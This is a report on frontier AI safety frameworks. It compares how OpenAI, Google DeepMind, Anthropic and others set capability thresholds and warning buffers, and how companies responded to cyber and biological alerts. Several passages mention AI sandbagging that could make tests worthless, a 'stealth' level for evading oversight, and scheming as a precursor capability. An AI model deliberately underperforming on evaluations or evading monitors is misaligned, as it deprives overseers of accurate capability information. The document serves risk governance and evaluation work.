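Both definitions are also vague, according to the commentary. The CBRN levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework does not explain in practical terms. It's also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level.

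### OpenAI's indicators

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as roughly the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI tracks a category only if, among other conditions, it can be measured with tests that closely follow the potential for the harm in question. Some abilities that do not meet all the conditions become "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical levels. One of these is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The lack of levels for sandbagging is awkward because a model that was good at it could make the tests in all three tracked categories worthless. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a conservative upper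 bound for the model's true score.

OpenAI's process starts with *scalable evaluations*, automated tests required before deployment for every model the framework covers. They measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI tries to test the model at its strongest, so it uses the highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from models.

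Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group *may* conclude that the model is below the capability thresholds and recommend no further action. It may also find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a *deep dive*, which might involve attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organisations.

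A high score does not oblige the group to take any particular one of these steps. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how reliable the tests are. The group can overrule a low score as well as a high one, because the wording "may conclude" leaves it free to investigate a model that passed every test. In August 2026, for instance, internal evaluations and expert assessments led OpenAI to announce, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

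Unlike Google DeepMind's alert threshold, OpenAI's indicative threshold has no explicit safety buffer. Any advance notice comes from the test being easier than the real task. If a model can answer questions about laboratory work a year before it can guide a novice through that work, a threshold on the question test will give about a year's warning, but it will give none if the model acquires both abilities at once.

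OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, even before any formal finding. This gives it another source of advance notice, but the judgment would be a forecast rather than a test result, and the framework does not describe how the company makes such forecasts.

### High and Critical

OpenAI gives each tracked category two capability thresholds. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a *Critical* one creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

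In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process itself. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks, for example by carrying out attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from beginning to end. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a general goal.

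For self-improvement, High means that the model helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means meeting either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a generation of progress (for example, from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months.

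OpenAI's lagging indicator contains one of the few numbers in these capability thresholds, but it would be a poor early warning. By the time OpenAI had confirmed several months of progress at five times the old speed, its models would have advanced by several generations. The leading indicator could trigger sooner, but "superhuman" is far more open to argument than a fivefold speedup.

OpenAI's framework is firmer about what each level requires than about how OpenAI decides that a model has reached it. A model that is High in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment and strong security during development. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only the security. For Critical models, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified what protections would be adequate. This is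 a hard limit by any reasonable reading, but it applies only after people decide that the model is Critical.

In OpenAI's framework, the High level also serves as an early warning for Critical. OpenAI makes this explicit for self-improvement, writing that by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that a Critical model would require. The 2025 version dropped the previous version's "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in OpenAI's work. A year later, Google DeepMind added lower levels to its own framework, which suggests that the two companies have drawn different conclusions about whether such levels help.

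The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. A board committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse a decision.

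### A framework due for replacement

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it thought the document no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November did not include a successor. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI used the existing thresholds to designate a model as Critical for the first time. In May, it had also introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

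According to Constantin, an OpenAI rule from August requires close monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent in computation. Staff can apply the rule without deciding whether a model is High or Critical in any area, but they need a way to tell whether it is as capable as Sol, which is probably easier than telling whether it could help a terrorist.

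OpenAI has also suggested industry-wide thresholds. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before each step up in capability, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It is considering measuring these steps with *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. Perplexity is simple to calculate but only distantly related to any particular harm. The proposal is not part of any framework in force.

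### Microsoft, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework also begins by testing general abilities. Its *leading-indicator assessment* uses benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on the theory that models acquire these before they become dangerous. If a model scores high enough, Microsoft assesses it more deeply for capabilities in CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and rates the risk from low to critical. Microsoft can run general benchmarks cheaply and often, but as with Google DeepMind's quick check, they can miss a model that is mediocre in general and dangerous at one thing.

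Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. It defines *red lines*, which mark intolerable risks, and *yellow lines*, which are early-warning indicators. The lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone as usual while they continue to monitor it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone calls for suspending development, deployment or both. On paper, a yellow line is stricter than a Google DeepMind alert threshold because crossing it requires more than a review.

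### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's markers compared

| Marker | What is measured | What crossing requires | Who decides | Is the number public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Closeness to a CCL, judged from tests, expert opinion and other information | An assessment of the model and a response plan | Not specified in version 3.1 | No |
| Google DeepMind: TCL | Ability to cause significant harm with CBRN threats, or to evade oversight | A risk assessment, and acceptance of the remaining risk before external release | An unnamed "governance function" | No number, only a description |
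| Google DeepMind: CCL | Ability to cause severe harm | The same, plus a safety case | An unnamed "governance function" | No number, only a description |
| OpenAI: indicative threshold | Scores on automated proxy tests | No fixed action; a deep dive is one option | Safety Advisory Group | No, though OpenAI sets it in advance |
| OpenAI: High | Ability that significantly increases an existing risk | Security controls during development and, except for self-improvement, safeguards before deployment | OpenAI Leadership, with the group's advice | No number, only a description |
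| OpenAI: Critical | Ability that creates an unprecedented threat | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI Leadership, with the group's advice | Only for self-improvement (one-fifth of the 2024 time) |

### How precise are the thresholds?

The most thorough comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025, before version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework came out. They graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

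Thresholds fall under what the researchers call risk analysis and evaluation. They wanted a company to state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, choose a measurable indicator of danger, and pair that indicator with a measurable standard for its safeguards. In the earlier example of a biology test, a score of 60 would be the indicator and a jailbreak rate below 5 percent would be the standard. The company would also have to explain why 5 percent was low enough.

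No company did well on this part of the assessment, where the median score was 17 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39 percent, the lowest such figure among the four parts, compared with 75 percent for governance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions anyone could check. As the researchers suggest, governance probably scored higher because companies can copy good practice from other industries, whereas nobody yet has a mature way to analyse the risks of frontier AI.

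The percentages are measured against a demanding standard. The researchers took their criteria from an earlier proposal, which drew on practice in fields like nuclear power and aviation. Its lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could have earned marks for a precise threshold set at a badly chosen level.

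They also found that some revisions had made commitments less specific without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's framework lost detail between versions 2.0 and 3.1. In version 2.0, one CCL for machine-learning research covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.1 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, gives no multiple and compares progress with "historical rates". A model that could double the speed of research but had not yet done so would have met the old definition but not the new one. "Historical rates" could also come to include recent, faster years, making any given speed look less exceptional.

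The cyber threshold changed in a similar way. Version 2.0 referred to cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, while version 3.1 refers to enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The change log mentions neither edit. When the company issued version 3.0 in September 2025, Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the threats that most needed strict governance. A definition based on harm is arguably closer to what matters than one based on cost, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

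OpenAI kept more of its fixed baselines, including 2024 for self-improvement and the tools available in 2021 for biology. But the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, and so commit OpenAI to little. This criticism is fair. OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and a precise capability threshold is of limited use if nobody can tell when the safeguards tied to it are adequate.

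Google DeepMind and OpenAI also take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind may count an equally capable, poorly guarded public model as evidence that its own release would add little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The SaferAI researchers warn that judging risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. This could happen even if no company moved a capability threshold, because the safeguards required at that threshold could become weaker.

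## How is a warning level set so that it sounds early enough?

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds they warn of, but does not publish the distance between them. The right distance, or safety buffer, depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, how long it needs to prepare safeguards, and how much a test can understate a model's capabilities. A developer that can estimate these quantities can calculate the buffer with simple arithmetic.

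### Calculating the safety buffer

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of C, and scores rise by g points a month as the developer trains new versions. The developer tests every T1 months and needs T2 months after an alarm to get its safeguards ready. The test understates the model's ability by e points because of the elicitation gap. Scores also have a random error, which varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of s points. The developer chooses z, the number of standard deviations to allow for. If the errors follow a bell curve, z = 1.64 leaves a 5 percent chance that random error lowers a score by more than 1.64s points.

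The worst case is a model that scores just under the warning level, A, and so raises no alarm. Its real ability could already be as high as A + e + zs. It gains another g × T1 points before the next test, which does raise the alarm, and g × T2 points while staff prepare the safeguards. They finish in time only if the total is no more than C, so the highest warning level that still works is:

A = C − g(T1 + T2) − e − zs

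As an invented example, let C = 70, g = 4, T1 = 3, T2 = 2, e = 5, s = 4 and z = 1.64. Subtracting 20 points for progress, 5 for the elicitation gap and about 6.6 for measurement error from C puts A at about 38. A model that scores just below 38 in January might really be at 50. It would reach 62 by the April test and 70 in June, just as the safeguards become ready.

If progress doubles to 8 points a month, A falls to about 18. A model that scores 20 then sets off the alarm with 50 points still to go. Blind guessing scores about 25 on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so practically every model would set off the alarm, even one with no knowledge of biology. The developer would learn nothing from the alarm and might as well run its harder tests on every model.

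It can raise the level again by testing more often or by preparing earlier:

| Invented case | Warning level |
|---|---|
| 4 points a month, tests every 3 months, 2 months to prepare | 38 |
| The same, with tests every 6 months | 26 |
| 8 points a month, tests every 3 months, 2 months to prepare | 18 |
| The same, with monthly tests | 34 |
| The same, with tests every 3 months and safeguards ready in advance | 34 |
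| The same, with monthly tests and safeguards ready in advance | 50 |

A more precise test would help much less. If scores rise 8 points a month, halving the measurement error would raise the warning level by only 3.3 points, which is less than two weeks of progress. When models improve quickly, a developer probably gains more from building safeguards early than from refining the score it uses to decide when to start.

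The most troublesome input to the formula is g. An error of one point a month shifts the warning level by five points, and both the measured rate of AI progress and the tests behind it are unstable. Scores may also jump when a new model arrives instead of rising steadily, so a cautious developer would use the largest gain it thinks plausible. The elicitation gap is also hard to estimate, because a developer learns how large it was only after someone gets better performance out of the model.

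A fixed testing schedule may not suit every model either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists planned increases in model size and the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to test. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so before publishing it cannot rely on next quarter's test to catch what this quarter's test missed.

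### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

A low warning level causes more false alarms, in which staff respond to a model that turns out to be harmless, and a high one causes more missed alarms. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, quote a participant in a public consultation who said that a training computation threshold subjects too many models to extra scrutiny if it is too low and becomes "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk" if it is too high.

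The balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. Acting wastes F if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Doing nothing costs M if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

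If a missed alarm does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. A developer that waits until danger is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally harmful.

The same ratio can be used to choose z. In the first example, a model that scores exactly 38 has about a 5 percent chance of becoming dangerous before the safeguards are ready, assuming the worst timing and no other information about the model. That is almost exactly the probability at which a ratio of 20 to 1 justifies acting. With a ratio of 1 to 1, z would be 0 and the warning level 45. With a ratio of 100 to 1, z would be about 2.33 and the level about 36. Debating the speed of progress is therefore more useful than debating how bad a missed alarm would be, because a hundredfold change in the ratio moves the level by only nine points,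 whereas doubling the speed moves it by 20.

The rule assumes that staff respond equally well to every alarm, even though 20 of every 21 alarms are false when the probability is exactly 1 in 21.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by making the first response to a warning small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a missed alarm does 1,000 units of harm, a delayed release does 50 and a week of harder tests does 1. Delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 5 percent, but the harder tests are worthwhile above about 0.1 percent, provided that they would reveal the danger in time. This is a good argument for having a soft warning level as well as a hard limit, because the developer can set the warning level very low if crossing it only leads to more tests.

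### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic tried to quantify its buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It classified Anthropic's models at the time as ASL-2. It defined an ASL-3 model as one that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

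Anthropic measured the buffer in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in training methods. If a better method gets the same result from half the computation, the effective compute of a model trained with it is twice the computation actually used. Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern, and it committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

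Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the alarm should go off at 100, a sixfold margin. A model tested at 99 would pass, and the next test would come at 396, four times as much. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 before 600 to cover everything else, including the time the tests take.

Spacing tests by scale rather than by date limits how much a model can gain between tests, because the tests happen sooner if training speeds up. Anthropic added a test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable without a new training run. It also accounted for part of the elicitation gap by defining ASL-3 to include any model that could become dangerous with further work costing less than 1 percent of its training.

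A factor of 1.5 would leave little time to prepare safeguards while training continued. But Anthropic promised to pause training after an alarm if the security measures for the next level were not ready. A pause reduces growth during T2 to zero in the formula, so a company that will pause needs a smaller buffer than one that intends to keep training. Anthropic's alarm was therefore both a warning and a hard limit, like the equipment that shuts down a reactor before it reaches a safety limit.

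The policy covered warnings that came too early and warnings that came too late. During the pause, staff would find out whether the test had been "overly conservative", meaning its buffer was larger than sixfold. If it had, and the model was nowhere near the next level, they would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately restrict access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The policy also let the company start with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and run more thorough ones only if the model did well.

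All of this depended on knowing how large the buffer was. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, available on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the tests in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

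The tests fell short because, to confirm a sixfold buffer, Anthropic would have needed to know how a model six times larger would perform, and what performance would be dangerous, before anyone had built such a model. This also weakened the procedure for false alarms, because if staff could not tell whether a buffer was twofold or twentyfold, they had no firm way to call a test overly conservative.

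Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, according to the review, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The latest round had finished three days late, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. In the invented example, the longer interval lowers the warning level from 38 to 26, and perfect elicitation could recover only 5 of those points. The real effect was probably smaller, because the calendar rule was mainly meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Still, a company that tests less often needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic did not announce one in the review.

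Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July of that year, and its main chapters cover safety roadmaps and risk reports.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

To use the formula, developers first need to determine the dangerous score. They generally start with *threat modelling*, in which they map the steps from a model to a disaster. They can begin with the disaster and work out how a model might contribute, or begin with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Threat modelling usually produces a list of tasks that an attacker would need help with, which developers must then turn into a score.

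*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which later supplied SaferAI's grading criteria, proposes that a developer first state its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. An example is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then pairs a *key risk indicator*, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the risk indicator's threshold, the safeguards must meet the control indicator's threshold, and development stops until they do.

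Any two of the three values determine the third. Suppose a company tolerates a 1 percent chance of a serious attack each year, and a model scoring 70 would create a 20 percent chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to prevent 95 percent of that risk. If they can prevent only 80 percent, the remaining risk is 4 percent. The company must either admit that it tolerates 4 percent or limit itself to a weaker model whose risk without safeguards is no more than 5 percent. Campos and colleagues think that developers will usually have to limit the model's capability, because few safeguards exist against the most serious harms.

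The dangerous score, C, depends partly on the company's safeguards. Better safeguards can justify a higher C, but a company that discovers a new jailbreak may have to lower both C and the warning level immediately, even though its models are no more capable than before.

The difficult part is linking a score to a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest a *Delphi survey*, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. The experts might be asked which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to the probability that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company. Scores on a test built from such tasks would correspond to real-world risk, which scores on most benchmarks do not. But the link would still rest on expert opinion, and an error of 10 points in C moves the warning level by 10 points, far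 more than the measurement error in the example.

The proposal also shortens T2, because a developer can model the risks, set its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need before the final training run begins. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for new dangers have to wait for the model. Shortening T2 was one of the two most effective changes in the table.

A buffer can also be stated directly as a probability. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an older proposal from a policy research group, tentatively suggested setting the threshold for ASL-3 100 times lower than the one for ASL-4, before counting any safeguards. If a company set the upper threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per year, the lower one would be 1 in a million. However, nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities for AI well enough to notice when a model passes one.

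The choice of baseline can also move C. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a static baseline, which is fixed at some date, from a marginal one, which counts only the risk a new model adds to what is already available. Under a marginal baseline, small additions can accumulate, which the forum calls "risk creep". C then rises as the industry advances, and A rises with it, so the alarm could sound later every year even if a company keeps its buffer at 32 points.

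### Precursory capabilities

A developer can avoid some of this arithmetic by watching for the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes building frameworks around these *precursory capabilities*, which he calls "but for" skills because the dangerous act would be impossible without them. They form a chain from basic abilities to catastrophic ones, and the last few can serve as "penultimate redlines". His worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

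Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such skills would be easier to test for than today's loosely worded thresholds. Observers can reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework, but they have less room to disagree about whether a model has a narrow skill. He wants standards bodies to agree on one list of skills for the whole industry, with the Frontier Model Forum starting the work. Outsiders could then compare companies and see how far along the chain each model is.

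As with other easy tests, a failure is reassuring, but a pass may mean very little. For example, reading is a "but for" skill for giving advice about pathogens, and every language model can read. To be useful as a warning, a skill has to come late in the chain but early enough to leave time for a response. The list does not show how many months separate one skill from the next, so a developer still needs something like g.

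The skill also has to be necessary. Campos and colleagues mention a development that could have undermined such a list. Risk assessments might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only through knowledge it learned in training. Once models could take in very long documents, a user could supply that knowledge instead. A test of what the model had memorised would then have found the precursor missing when the danger was already present. This is a reason to watch several routes to the same harm and to keep some tests of the whole task.

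### A template with two published scores

The numbers behind most frameworks are private. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for companies to fill in, has a developer publish two scores for each danger. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the dangerous level. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model at that level would score. These are A and C in the formula, so anyone could calculate the gap between them and judge whether it was wide enough.

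METR wrote the template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. These companies start with cheap public benchmarks and set "pre-hazard thresholds" significantly below the scores of both human experts and chosen reference models. If a model reaches any of these thresholds, the company must start the thorough evaluations it had been allowed to skip.

A hard test can leave little room for a warning level below the expert score, as the template's reference scores show. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4 percent, OpenAI's o1 scored 33 percent and its older GPT-4o 20 percent. If a developer treated the expert score as dangerous and subtracted the same 31.6 points as in the first invented example, the warning level would be about 7 percent, which GPT-4o had already far exceeded. Scores on a harder test may well rise more slowly,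 so the deduction could be smaller in practice. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test where experts scored 79 percent, the same subtraction would give a warning level of about 47 percent, which GPT-4o had also exceeded, scoring 57.4 percent.

METR also has developers forecast when they will reach a threshold. They estimate how scores rise with training computation and share the results with the chief executive and, every three to six months, with an outside auditor. Once the stricter rules apply, they repeat the full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before training a leading model further, they must also write a safety case that the next increase in scale will not take it past a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve it. A developer that assesses each increase in advance relies less on a buffer.

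### What experts think thresholds should look like

For a white paper from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on how to set thresholds. Of the 379 people they invited in September and October 2024, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were outside researchers. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

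The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average score (1.56), and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54. The idea that AI companies should set thresholds alone scored lowest (−1.43). The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08).

The experts agreed less strongly that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges. That statement averaged only 0.62, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share in the survey. This fits poorly with the wish for outside verification, because an outsider can check a score against a number far more easily than against a description. The experts did want thresholds to account for uncertainty (1.38), which is the purpose of the last two terms in the buffer formula.

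The experts' answers support using risk thresholds as soft markers. They agreed strongly that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should examine the model further before deploying it (1.49). Their average answer on a strict rule against deploying such a model was 0.00, which the researchers attribute mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. Support for action was firmer for capability thresholds. The experts thought a company should pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place (0.83), and agreed more strongly if the model had crossed a red line, meaning an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27).

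They also favoured regular testing, at set intervals or after a given increase in training computation (1.41), over testing during training (0.83). A developer that tests only finished models has to allow for all the capability a model gains in a training run, so this preference calls for a larger buffer.

These averages are best read as a rough guide to expert opinion in late 2024. Every question was optional, and only about 116 of the 166 participants finished the survey. The paper also reports that 55 did not finish, which would bring the total to 171. The researchers concede that a long questionnaire about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

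The sharpest disagreements were between industry and everyone else, although only about 25 of the respondents who finished worked in the private sector. Other respondents tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from a judgement of unacceptable risk (0.70), while those from industry were close to neutral (−0.08). Industry respondents were also less worried about the limits of current evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). If developers share that confidence, they will tend to choose smaller values for e and s, and their alarms will sound later.

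## What did companies do when a warning level was reached?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI reported warnings about at least ten models between spring 2025 and autumn 2026. Some were alerts that a model was close to a capability threshold, and others were precautionary designations of models that might already have crossed one. The companies released all ten models, although they first released two to a limited group or with limited functions.

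### Google DeepMind's cyber alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off Google DeepMind's alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1, a critical capability level (CCL). Google had released the model by 2 April 2025, when a spokesperson said the company had tested it beforehand. Fortune (2025) reported that a week later Google still had not published a model card, which summarises a model's tests, so people were using the model before outsiders could learn the results.

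Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the company had responded by putting safeguards in place and testing more often. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel, also reached the cyber alert threshold. It solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a set of 48 hacking challenges. Testers gave it 50 attempts at each hard challenge and counted one success as a solution, which suits an early warning because a real attacker can also keep trying. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and decided that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL).

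By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It used unintended shortcuts in two of them, but the experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. The company had expected this test to become too easy, so it had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulated attacks from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and the company concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL).

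This is roughly how a warning level should work, but 13 challenges is a small number. If they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would still fail all 13 about one time in 18 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

After an alert, the company can no longer assume that its next models will stay below the CCL until the next regular test, so it has to examine them more closely. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (February 2026), Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests on that model. It was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but, like that model, reached the alert threshold and stayed below the CCL.

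In May, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash without a new full assessment because it had found no material gain in dangerous abilities over Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company still ran extra cyber tests because of the earlier alerts. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the cyber alert threshold in August. A month later, the company relied on that model's results to clear Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) mentions no extra cyber tests. If the company ran none, the alert no longer led to extra testing, its most useful consequence, for that model, although the company had again found no material gain in dangerous abilities.

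### Google DeepMind's biological and chemical alerts

Deep Think was also the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and the main evidence for this was expert opinion. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside tried to get the model's help with specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantially more help than a web search with some stages, but it did not consistently get users past all the main obstacles.

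Google DeepMind released Deep Think before it could determine whether the model had reached the CCL itself. The company added safeguards against dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review of suspicious use, and a procedure for disabling abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch. The protection of the model's weights already met the standard for that CCL, so the company treated Deep Think much as it would have treated a model that had reached it.

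In November, three to four months after the release, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". By then it had also revised its framework. Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new CBRN alert threshold, which the company called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

However, Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning experiments, and showed no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Outsiders cannot tell to what extent the alert stopped because the company had learned more about the danger, and to what extent because it had changed the threshold. The other evidence was fairly reassuring. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save technically trained people time but gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. The company also kept its CBRN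 safeguards after the alert stopped, which limited the harm a badly chosen new threshold could do.

The CBRN alert returned with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. The company judged that the model was still below the CCL because the average score was modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering is the stronger reason, since a novice might not know how to do it. The average score is less reassuring because an attacker needs only one successful approach. The company released the model with updated safeguards.

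In the same card, the company ruled out the CBRN Tracked Capability Level, which covers less severe harm than the CCL, "with reasonable confidence". This is odd because a model that reached an alert threshold only marginally below the CCL would normally have passed the lower level already. Either the alert is triggered much earlier than the framework suggests, or the two levels measure different kinds of help.

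### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to trusted cybersecurity defenders because of its advanced cyber abilities. Paying developers and subscribers were to get access later, The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the Tracked Capability Level for stealth (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google had added safeguards in response.

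This statement is harder to interpret than the one about Deep Think because of the word "approaching." An alert is supposed to show that a model is close to a CCL, so the company may only have been reporting alerts. But it also uses "cannot rule out" when a model may already have crossed a threshold, and thezvi took the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed some.

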